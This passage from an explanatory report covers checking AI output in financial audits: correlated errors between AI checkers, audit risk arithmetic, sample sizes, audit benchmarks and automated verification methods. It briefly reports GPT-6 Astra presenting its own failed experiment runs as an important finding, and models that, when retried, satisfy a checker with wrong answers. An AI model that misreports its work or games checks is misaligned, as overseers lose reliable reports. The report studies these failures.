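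Even so, using a different vendor's model as the checker barely helped. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much. In the running example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents about 4 missed errors out of 200. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both miss rates from 30% to 25% prevents about 7.

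More checkers don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so the figures probably don't apply to reading an invoice total. But an auditor should still treat approval from several models as much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

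*SynthAVE* (2026) is more favourable to panels. In a project that labelled e-commerce data, 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel still beat every single judge, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Changing the model family also helped more than changing the prompt, with correlations of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. The FRC considers that a model can meaningfully review its own output if the second prompt sets different priorities. That may be true, but a new prompt seems to add less independence than a new model.

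The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

A firm can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. For a sales contract, the pair might be "the buyer may return the goods" and "the buyer may not return the goods". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are both right. In their illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the test finds 6 of the 10 shared errors.

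Some shared misses come from the input rather than the models. If software misreads a blurred 8 as a 3 before either check runs, both will confirm the 3. A check that uses other evidence, such as the customer's confirmation of the balance, fails for different reasons. Two checks with complementary strengths can miss fewer errors together than independent checks would. In principle, two checks that each miss 30% of errors could have no misses in common.

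### The audit risk model

Auditors have used similar arithmetic for decades:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the terms. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to material misstatement before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls won't prevent or detect the misstatement in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures won't detect it. The product of these three risks is audit risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts.

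An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, gives the multiplication and splits detection risk between analytical procedures and detailed tests. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and thinks the company's controls would miss a material misstatement 50% of the time and the auditor's analytical procedures would miss it 30% of the time. The detailed tests can then miss it up to 33% of the time, because 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33.

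The model describes the chance of a material misstatement in an account, not the share of wrong figures in a file, but the same logic applies to both. The rates can be multiplied only if each layer examines what the previous one let through. In the running example, the reviewer sees only what the automated check caught, so an auditor who multiplied the error and miss rates (2% × 30% × 23%) would expect 14 errors to remain when the actual number is 92.

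Critics have long objected that the risks depend on each other. In Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler imagine two firms with identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. More material misstatements are likely to arise at the riskier firm, so the same controls are more likely to fail there. An auditor who assesses the controls alone will therefore set control risk too low.

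Dependent risks can be multiplied as long as each one is conditional on the failures before it. The PCAOB's appendix defines the risks of the auditor's own tests in this way, although it also calls the components "independent". Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, had 124 senior auditors and managers rate eight cases and found that their ratings of inherent and control risk rose together. They took this as a sign that auditors recognise that the two risks are dependent. This result doesn't show that auditors adjust by the right amount, and a firm assessing two AI checks may not make the same adjustment by instinct.

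The formula gives the chance that a material error exists and every layer misses it. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, raises a different objection, arguing that the more relevant figure is the chance of a material error given that the auditor has accepted the balance. That chance also depends on how often the tests reject correct balances.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, works through an example in which a material error has a 25% chance of existing and the three layers miss it 30%, 40% and 25% of the time. The chance that an error exists and gets past all three layers is therefore 0.75%. The auditor also rejects some correct balances. With false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on the two audit tests, the chance that the balance is correct and passes both is 64.12%. The chance that an accepted balance contains a material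 error is therefore 0.75 / (0.75 + 64.12), or 1.16%. If the initial chance of error were 75%, the chance of an undetected error would be 2.25% before acceptance and 9.5% after it. Kinney doubted that auditors would use the formula that way when they expected a material error, since they would more likely try to estimate its size.

Kinney also warned that auditors might count inherent risk twice, by allowing for it when they rated controls and then multiplying by it again. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a vendor measured its 2% error rate after its own automated check had removed some errors, a firm that lowers the rate again to account for that check will expect too few errors.

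The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement that can't be measured precisely. The PCAOB's appendix also assumes that "nonsampling risk" is negligible. This is the risk that an auditor examines the right item but misses the error, or uses a procedure that could not have revealed it. A tool that reads every document removes sampling risk, so most of the remaining risk is nonsampling risk.

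### How many clean items show a low error rate

To learn what the checks have left behind, someone has to recheck a random sample. Suppose a person rechecks n figures and finds no errors. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below ε, that chance must be no more than 5%. As *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets out, this means

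n ≥ log(1/0.05) / log(1/(1 − ε))

The formula gives 58.4 for "below 5%", so the sample needs 59 clean items. For "below 0.5%" it gives 597.6, which rounds up to 598. The rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983, quickly approximates the sample size as 3 divided by the target rate. The population size hardly matters unless it is very small.

The PCAOB's sampling standard uses the round number of 60. An auditor who tests 60 items and finds no failures of a control may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. According to Kinney, an earlier standard included the number only to show auditors that 5 or 10 items were far too few. A colleague complained that it had become a standard itself, and called this the "5 and 5 will get ya 60" syndrome.

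A clean sample of 59 items is weak evidence that AI output is accurate. If 92 errors remain in 10,000 figures, a sample of 59 will contain none of them about 58% of the time, and a clean result supports only the claim that the error rate is below 5%. A clean sample of 598 supports the claim that the rate is below 0.5%, but even if the true rate is only 0.1%, a sample of that size will contain at least one error about 45% of the time. One error doesn't mean the output is bad, but the firm then needs a total of 947 items, with no further errors, to support the same claim, and it should plan for that before it starts.

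The formula also assumes that the person rechecking the sample sees every error. If they catch 77% of errors, a clean sample of 59 supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below 6.5%. If they catch 31%, the limit rises to 16%. Supporting a 5% limit would require a clean sample of 77 items at the 77% catch rate, or 192 at the 31% rate.

Errors also come in batches. A tool that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread all of that supplier's invoices. Kohli's formula for judges comes from survey sampling and also applies to these batches. If a sample has 60 figures, ten from each of six contracts, and the correlation between errors in the same contract is 0.5, it gives about as much information as 11 independent figures. Taking one figure from each of 60 contracts avoids most of this loss of information.

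A firm may want to make a separate statement about each type of document. For ten types, it can divide the 5% chance of a mistaken conclusion by ten. It then needs 104 clean items of each type to support the claim that every type has an error rate below 5%.

Estimating the automated check's detection rate is harder. In the running example, 60 of the 9,370 figures it passed are wrong, so a perfect recheck of 598 of them would find about 4. That result would give a 95% range of roughly 17 to 160 misses in the whole pool. Given the 140 errors the check flagged, its detection rate could then be anywhere from 47% to 89%. Seeded errors give a much narrower range for the same effort, if they resemble the real ones.

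None of these samples measures the size of errors in money, so a firm could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.5% of its figures are wrong and still have one material error among them. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any items for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as an item that could by itself contain a misstatement as large as they can tolerate.

### When a figure deserves a review

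The firm also has to decide which figures to send to a person. Let q be the chance that a figure is wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate, L the cost of a missed error and C the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is qL. With one, the firm pays C and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is C + q(1 − d)L. The review is worthwhile when

q × d × L > C

Suppose that in the running example a review costs £4, a missed error costs £500 on average, and the reviewer catches 77% of errors. A flagged figure has a 22% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it saves about £85 on average (0.22 × 0.77 × £500). A figure that passed the check has a 0.64% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it would save about £2.50, which is less than the review costs, and the firm should not review it. If missing an error in that figure would cost £5,000, the saving rises to about £25 and the firm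 should review it even without a flag.

The break-even chance of error is C / (dL), or about 1% here. With the 31% reviewer it is 2.6%. Without an automated check, every figure would have a 2% chance of being wrong, so under the rule the better reviewer would read everything and the worse one would read nothing. A firm with the worse reviewer should still improve its review before giving up on it.

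The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a simpler version for factories, assuming that reviewers catch everything. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the manufacturer should inspect every part if the defect rate exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a repair, and otherwise inspect none. In one example, a TV maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were bad, so testing them all wasted money. A department store with mistakes in 0.1% of transactions was right to check every one, because a check cost $0.25 and a later correction cost $500.

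Deming assumed that a bad part would always fail the final test, so the manufacturer would eventually learn about every defect and what it cost. A missed audit error may never be discovered, and if it is, investors may bear most of the loss. An audit firm that counts only its own cost of rework will review too little. An auditor also can't use the rule to justify skipping evidence that the standards require.

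The least reliable number is usually q. Some tools attach a confidence score to each output, but the score is useful here only if it matches the real error rate. If a tool assigns a 0.2% chance of error to figures that are wrong 5% of the time, the rule values a review at £0.77 instead of £19, and the figures go unreviewed.

### Watching for a rise in errors

A low error rate last month doesn't guarantee a low one this month, because a vendor may have updated the model or the clients' documents may have changed. According to Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, Deming's rule depends on continuous monitoring with control charts.

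A control chart plots the share of errors in regular samples and raises an alarm when that share goes outside set limits. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, gives the default limits as three standard errors above and below the usual rate. Suppose the firm rechecks 200 of the tool's figures each week, before any correction, and the usual error rate is 2%, or 4 errors. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or 0.99%, so the upper limit is 4.97%, or 9.9 errors. The chart therefore raises an alarm in any week with 10 or more errors.

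False alarms are rare, about one in every 134 weeks. But if the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the average sample contains 8 errors, which is still below the limit, and the chart misses the rise in about 72% of weeks. The firm will wait an average of three and a half weeks for an alarm, and there's about a one in four chance of no alarm in the first four weeks. With weekly samples of 800, the chart would miss the same rise in only about one week in five, but the firm would have to pay for four times as much rechecking.

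The limits assume that errors occur independently and that the mix of work stays the same. A batch of badly scanned invoices can set off the alarm even though the tool hasn't changed, and a run of easy documents can hide a real decline in its accuracy.

The chart also depends on how well the checkers catch errors. Suppose the true rate has risen to 4%, but the checkers have grown tired or trusting and now catch only 31% of errors. They will find two or three a week, fewer than the 4 that the firm considers normal. This low count won't trigger an alarm, because with samples of 200 the chart's lower limit is below zero. The firm can detect the problem by planting a few known errors in each week's sample and counting how many the checkers find.

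## Benchmark tests of AI on audit tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. In most of the audit benchmarks described here, researchers plant errors in real financial statements or reports and ask a language model to find them. The model's mistakes are the errors it fails to report and the faults it reports in correct documents. Researchers know which items are wrong, so they can count both kinds of mistake, which an auditor can't fully do in a live audit.

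### Finding an error and explaining it

In an early test from June 2025, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave faulty accounts to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that were already old by then. They started with 371 balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements from large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Companies keep most transaction records confidential, so they had GPT-4 invent transactions that added up to the lines of each statement. GPT-4 also added the errors by deleting a row, changing a number, adding a plausible row or moving a row to the wrong category.

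Both models accepted every clean statement and rejected every faulty one. They did much worse at explaining what was wrong. GPT-4 had these results on samples of 150 faulty statements:

| Task | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the faulty row | 74% | 59% |
| Include the right accounting standard in five suggestions | 52% | 40% |
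| Complete every step of the audit | 4% | 3% |

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4 named the type of error only about 50% of the time, which contradicts the 90% and 75% in their results. Only their result for citing standards is near 50%.

To complete an audit, a model had to get every step right and produce a corrected table that matched the reference almost word for word. A sound correction in a different format could therefore fail. But GPT-4 found the faulty row in only 74% of the simpler cases, so many audits would have failed even under a more lenient standard.

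The perfect detection scores should also be read with some caution. GPT-3.5 achieved them too, so the task was probably easy. The invented transactions were few and matched a correct statement line by line, whereas a real company's ledger may be too long for a model to read at once.

Models find errors much less reliably when they have only the document. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 4,123 errors into 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, including research reports and contracts. Some errors need only general knowledge, such as the date 30 February. Others need financial knowledge, such as "price-to-book ratio" in place of "price-to-earnings ratio". The hardest need reasoning across the document, such as a claim of 10.9% growth when a later table shows 5.7%.

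The best of the models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. He and colleagues also had people do the task.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o: detection rate | GPT-4o: precision | People: detection rate | People: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

He and colleagues rank the results by F1 score, which combines the detection rate and precision into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). People scored 64% and GPT-4o scored 48%. GPT-4o found more of the errors in all three categories, but it scored lower because it raised many more false alarms. An auditor might reasonably prefer GPT-4o if checking a flag takes seconds, but not if it takes half an hour.

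GPT-4o may have found the errors more easily because it wrote them and helped to screen them before five experts checked them. But a flag counted as correct only if the model also named the right type of error, so some flags scored as false alarms would have led an auditor to a real error.

F1 scores fell from 40% to 17% as document length rose from about 2,500 words to 50,000. Models trained for finance did not always do better. Fin-R1 scored 3%, while the general model it was based on scored 10%.

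### False alarms on clean accounts

The two old models in the 2025 test raised no false alarms, but much newer models raised a great many in a May 2026 test. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the annual accounts of 43 S&P 500 companies and made 62 faulty versions, each with one number changed by 0.5% to more than 20%. Fourteen models received the same list of checks, such as whether net income matched in the income statement and the cash flow statement.

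| System | Detection rate | False alarms on clean accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules, no AI | 52% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged every account, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can tell accounts with errors from those without. Their precision was 59% only because 59% of the accounts contained an error, and it would have been 2% if only 2% had contained one.

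The models' arithmetic was mostly right. Panda attributed 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms to real differences with innocent explanations. The models received simplified accounts that left out some lines. For example, Cisco's cash, customer debts and inventory came to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported the difference as an error, but it consisted of assets that the simplified accounts didn't list.

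The instructions probably contributed to these results, since they listed simple sums for the models to check and didn't warn that some lines might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not compare the models on it, and cautions against reading the results as a ranking. They don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at accounting than Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. But an auditor could easily give a tool a checklist and an incomplete extract, so a firm certifying such a tool should include clean but incomplete documents in its tests.

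Fixed rules also involve a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Panda's 15 rules covered only relationships that held exactly in the clean accounts. They raised no false alarms but caught 53% of the full set of 1,942 faulty versions. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. One added rule compared spending on equipment with total cash used for investing, which differ whenever a company also buys another business.

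Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on decimals that made the errors easier to spot. A 0.5% change turns $532 million into $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the changed figures, the model detected 49 of 62 errors (79%), still with no false alarms. Because the sample is small, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 87%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

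Panda also reviews other benchmarks in which models performed poorly on complicated layouts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% on simple financial spreadsheets and 49% on complex ones. In FinAuditing, which uses the machine-readable data in company filings, accuracy dropped by 60–90% when the task involved several documents with nested categories.

### Fraud that adds up

A seeded error usually contradicts another figure or a fact, but a careful fraud may not. Suppose Larkfell deliberately recorded the hotel's July delivery in June, and its annual report attributes the extra revenue to strong demand for desks. The totals could all agree, and the sentence about demand might be partly true.

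Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested models on misleading accounts of this kind. They used enforcement cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the filings of the companies involved. The models had three tasks:

- decide whether management's explanation of a change in profit is correct, given the original and corrected figures, and name the true cause
- decide whether a passage from the company's report is misleading, given only that passage
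- sort a description of the misconduct into one of five categories, such as early recording of revenue or late recording of expenses

Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families all struggled to connect the figures, the company's wording and the fraud. This is discouraging because two of the tasks give the model corrected figures or a description of the misconduct, which an auditor wouldn't have during the audit. Only the task with the company's own passage resembles live work, and an auditor doing that work would also have the ledger.

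The cases also come from frauds that the SEC found, so the benchmark can't include undetected schemes, which may be the ones that models are worst at recognising.

### Planning an audit

Much audit work has no single correct answer. In *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), ICAEW technical manager Helen Pierpoint asked Microsoft's Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 3 to plan the audit of a fictional luxury retailer. Copilot had also created the retailer and its warning signs, which included falling revenue with rising margins, high turnover among finance staff and a smaller allowance for stock that might not sell.

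The chatbots set materiality at very different levels. Claude used 5% of profit before tax, the lowest figure of the three, while Copilot used 0.75% of revenue. On Larkfell's accounts, Claude's method would give £30,000 and Copilot's £60,000, so the £45,000 hotel sale would be material only under Claude's method. Yet an auditor could defend either percentage as a starting point.

The reasons they gave were weaker than the percentages. Copilot justified its choice of revenue by calling it "stable", although the retailer's revenue had fallen. It also left revenue out of its list of risks, even though auditing standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue.

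Claude made a similar mistake when it set performance materiality, a lower threshold that auditors use in testing so that small errors don't add up to a material one. It chose 75% of materiality, the top of the range that firms commonly use, partly because the retailer had "no significant history of misstatements". Pierpoint had told it nothing about past misstatements. It also overlooked the new finance director and the staff turnover, which might have justified a lower threshold and more testing. (The article also credits Claude with 60%, but the context suggests that this figure was Copilot's.)

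None of the three AI tools rounded all the percentage changes correctly. Grok did better on risks, linking each to the relevant auditing standard and raising the question of whether the retailer could stay in business.

Pierpoint reports one plan from each chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the variation comes from the models and how much would appear if one model did the task twice. All three models are also out of date. The trial is still a useful example of how a plan can look professional but rest on a fact the model made up.

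### Newer models on real office work

These audit tests don't include the models that led the field in late 2026. The closest evidence for those models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and has tried giving some of its own work to AI. The tasks involve reading, analysis and judgement, though not auditing, and people grade the results by the standard they apply to colleagues.

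Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of tests in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye count such a score as a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back.

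In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. An audit agent could make a similar error if it failed to open a batch of invoices and then reported that the client had no evidence for the purchases.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. The six models included the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high rank on general benchmarks didn't mean a model could do this work unaided.

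The October averages slightly understate what AI can do because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to get it right most of the time. They also don't show the error rate for any particular step. A working paper that meets 65% of a reviewer's criteria may need only small corrections, or it may lack the one piece of evidence its conclusion depends on.

### How a detector scores journal entries

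Software that searches a ledger for unusual entries often has no examples of fraud to learn from. One common design is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each entry and then rebuild it. It works in five steps:

1. The software turns each journal entry into a row of numbers that represent the account, the user, the time, the amount and so on.
2. The network squeezes the row through a layer with room for only a few numbers, so it can't simply copy the entry.
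3. It tries to rebuild the full row from those few numbers.
4. During training, the software adjusts the network over many passes through the ledger to make the rebuilt rows as close to the originals as possible. Common patterns have the most influence, so the network learns those best.
5. The software then scores each entry by how badly the network rebuilds it, and flags the highest scores.

A simple score is the sum of the squared differences between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

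score = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Suppose Larkfell's sales clerk normally records sales during the day. The table compares a routine entry with one that the finance director posted at 11 p.m.

| Field | Routine entry | Rebuilt as | Late entry | Rebuilt as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk posted it (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Director posted it (1 = yes) | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Time, as a share of the day | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
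| Amount, as a share of the largest entry | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Score | | 0.003 | | 1.41 |

The network reconstructed the late entry as something closer to a clerk's daytime sale, so the score is high. Most of the score comes from the two fields that record who posted the entry, so the auditor can start there.

The hotel sale would probably get a low score. If the clerk recorded it on a June afternoon for an ordinary amount, nothing in the ledger is unusual. The error shows up only on the haulier's delivery note, which the network isn't given. A fraud repeated every week may also score low, because the network learns it as part of the normal pattern.

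Fraud is so rare that most flags will be false alarms even if the detector is good. If 20 of 100,000 entries are fraudulent and the detector flags the 1,000 with the highest scores, its precision can't exceed 2%.

Published accuracy figures can make AI look far better at detecting fraud than it would be in practice, because researchers often test on samples with a lot of fraud. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that classify whole sets of accounts. One used 160 companies from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, 40 of them fraudulent, and classified about 91% of the companies correctly. Calling every company honest would have been right for 75%. If the accuracy was 91% for honest and fraudulent companies alike, precision (the share of flagged companies that were fraudulent) was about 77%. At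 the same accuracy, precision would be about 9% where one company in a hundred was fraudulent.

It is also hard to establish which accounts are wrong. Jadhav and colleagues collected 11,460 sets of annual accounts from 2,292 listed Indian companies for 2010 to 2014. Because the accounts came without labels, the researchers used language models to find critical remarks in the auditors' reports, and labelled 19.8% of the accounts as containing misinformation. This is a practical way to label thousands of accounts, but it assumes the auditors' findings are correct. If a detector caught a fraud that the auditor had missed, its correct result would count as a false alarm.

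### From test documents to a client's files

He and colleagues checked how realistic their seeded errors were by comparing them with 187 errors in 50 real documents. Reasoning errors made up 27% of the seeded errors but 18% of the real ones. Adjusting for this difference raises GPT-4o's overall detection rate from about 65% to 68%. The adjustment assumes that a seeded error is as hard to find as a real one of the same type, which the comparison doesn't establish. Seeding can leave traces that real mistakes don't have, such as the stray decimals in Panda's accounts.

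Another problem is leakage, where a model has been trained on the accounts used in the test. It may then recall the correct figure and flag the altered one without checking anything, which would not help with a client's unpublished accounts. Panda cites research in which altering financial statements reduced models' predictions to chance, a sign that the models had relied partly on memory. He and colleagues used only documents published after February 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested. That protection weakens with each new generation of models, especially since the benchmark is public.

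Benchmarks also leave out most of what an auditor knows about a client. Under the international standard on risk assessment, auditors are expected to question management, observe the business and inspect documents, and Pierpoint's chatbots could do none of this. The missing context can make a test harder than real work. With Cisco's full accounts, GPT-4.1 might have raised fewer false alarms. But it can also make a test easier, because a client's files contain duplicates, drafts, poor scans and false explanations, and most of the test documents had none of these.

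A firm can reduce some of these problems by building a private test from its finished audits, where client agreements allow it. The firm would need to round the seeded errors as the client would, include plenty of clean documents, and give the tool the same incomplete files that its auditors had. Most of the answers would come from the auditors' original conclusions, so they would include any mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

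## Tests of automated checks on AI output

A firm can check AI output automatically by tracing each claim to its source, applying fixed rules, running the tool several times, setting a threshold on a confidence score or asking a second model to review the work. Researchers tested all of these in 2025 and 2026, mostly on company filings, invoices and research papers rather than in live audits. Most of the checks are cheap and catch some errors well, but each misses certain kinds of error. A firm needs to know which kinds before it decides how much of the output a person should still read.

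### Tracing a claim to its source

To trace a summary, software splits it into single claims, looks for the passage behind each one and compares the two. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sorts the results into four groups:

- Verified: the memo gives operating income as $4.5 billion, and so does the company's annual report.
- Unverified: the memo gives the average sale as $89.11, but the source documents contain no such figure.
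- Refuted: the memo claims that the company didn't disclose its comparable sales growth, but it did.
- Not applicable: the memo calls the investment outlook "constructive", which is a judgement, so there is nothing to look up.

The conclusion of a working paper is usually a judgement too. Tracing can confirm the facts beneath it and leave the conclusion itself unchecked.

The simplest kind of tracing needs no second model. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten small open models 1,000 questions about figures in US company filings, with three pages of the filing for each question. The models had to give the figure, the page and an exact quote containing the figure. A program then checked that the answer was in the right format, that the page was one of the three, that the quote appeared on it word for word and that the figure was in the quote.

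Across the ten models, 6,310 answers passed every check, and 1,017 of those (16%) were wrong. The share was about 5% for the best model and 23% for one of the weaker ones. In 73 of the wrong answers, the model gave a figure when the pages didn't contain the one requested. The other 944 break down as follows:

| Error that passed every check | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit, such as thousands for millions | 57% |
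| Right line, but the wrong period or column | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

In one case, the model had to find Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which has four figures, but picked −2,874 instead of 3,145. The program accepted the answer because the quote was genuine and contained the number. The same check would pass an audit tool that took last year's figure from the correct line of a client's accounts. Nandula suggests making the model also quote the column heading and the statement of units.

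Telling the model which check it had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model can satisfy the program by finding another line that contains its wrong figure. A firm that reruns a tool until the output passes is therefore partly selecting for errors that the check can't detect. Letting the models reason at length before answering worked better, and for one of them it cut the number of wrong answers that passed from 112 to 56. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the program would be no better at catching the ones they did make.

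An exact quote is enough to check a figure, but a person or a tool has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that makes this judgment for each claim in a financial answer. Its F1 score for detecting unsupported claims was 91%, and it did worst on numerical claims, at 88%. A legal tool in *GANDR* (2026) gave the same verdict as two people with legal training on only 46% of claims, though they often agreed that a claim lacked support and differed only on what was wrong with it.

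The two people judged the tool's list of claims, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped while splitting up the text. Tracing also can't find what the output leaves out, such as the refund clause in Larkfell's hotel contract.

### Rules and recalculation

Fixed rules test whether a value has the right format, falls within a plausible range and agrees with other values. Suppose the invoice for Larkfell's hotel sale shows £45,000 before tax, £9,000 of tax and a total of £54,000. If software misreads the total as £51,000, the amounts no longer add up and the rule flags the invoice. If it misreads the delivery date 06/07/2026 as 7 June instead of 6 July, the invoice passes every rule, because 7 June is a real date in the right year and the amounts still add up.

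Some identifiers include check digits. An international bank account number has two, chosen so that the remainder is 1 when software rearranges the number, converts its letters to digits and divides the result by 97. Misreading any one digit changes the remainder. But the check doesn't show whether a valid account number belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested rules of this sort at the Singapore bank OCBC on public collections of invoices and advertising order forms. The rules added little because most of the errors were well-formed values and none of the documents had identifiers with check digits. In one case, a model gave a document's print date instead of its issue date, which no rule about dates would catch. Jin and colleagues expect rules to be more useful for documents that contain account numbers,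 such as trade orders.

Rules should also do better on some of the errors in Nandula's test. A figure a thousand times larger than last year's would fail a range check, but last year's figure copied into this year's column would probably pass. Adding more rules can also cause more false alarms. Panda found that a longer list caught every seeded error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

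Software can also recalculate figures stated in prose. If a draft states that Larkfell's margin rose by two points, the software can reconstruct the formula and calculate the change from the accounts. This helped *FinGround* most on calculated claims, where its F1 score was 18.9 points higher than that of a method that compares repeated answers.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Comparing repeated answers needs no source document. The firm asks the tool the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out they are. The usual measure is entropy:

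H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a tool reads the hotel contract ten times and gives the return period as 90 days in seven runs and 30 days in three. The entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61.

| Answers in ten runs | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine to one | 0.33 |
| Seven to three | 0.61 |
| Five to five | 0.69 |
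| All different | 2.30 |

The firm can flag any answer with an entropy above a chosen limit. Grouping answers by meaning keeps "90 days" and "three months" from counting as a disagreement. The entropy doesn't show which answer is right, and the seven runs could be the wrong ones.

AI answers to the same question can differ because the input is incomplete or because the question is hard. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) describes a test in which 12 model set-ups answered 470 questions about financing documents, such as what share of a company an investor would own after a funding round. Each set-up answered each question 20 times. If the answers to a question differ, at least one must be wrong. But the researchers later found that some of the excerpts they gave the models lacked the necessary evidence. An auditor who sees unstable answers should first check that the tool received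 the right pages.

The larger problem is that when the model makes the same error every time, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a reliable correct answer. Jin and colleagues ran their models five times on each document and measured how well agreement between runs separated right values from wrong ones. Agreement had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overall, agreement did no better than asking the model once how confident it was, which takes one run instead of five.

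*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats across runs stay as common or become more common as models get larger, so better models may not eliminate them. Four kinds of detection method performed poorly on these errors, but adding a second model improved detection.

### What a confidence score has to mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so about 90% of the figures that score 90% should be correct. A tool can rank every correct figure above every wrong one and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every correct figure 99% and every wrong one 95%, an auditor who trusts anything above 90% will accept every error.

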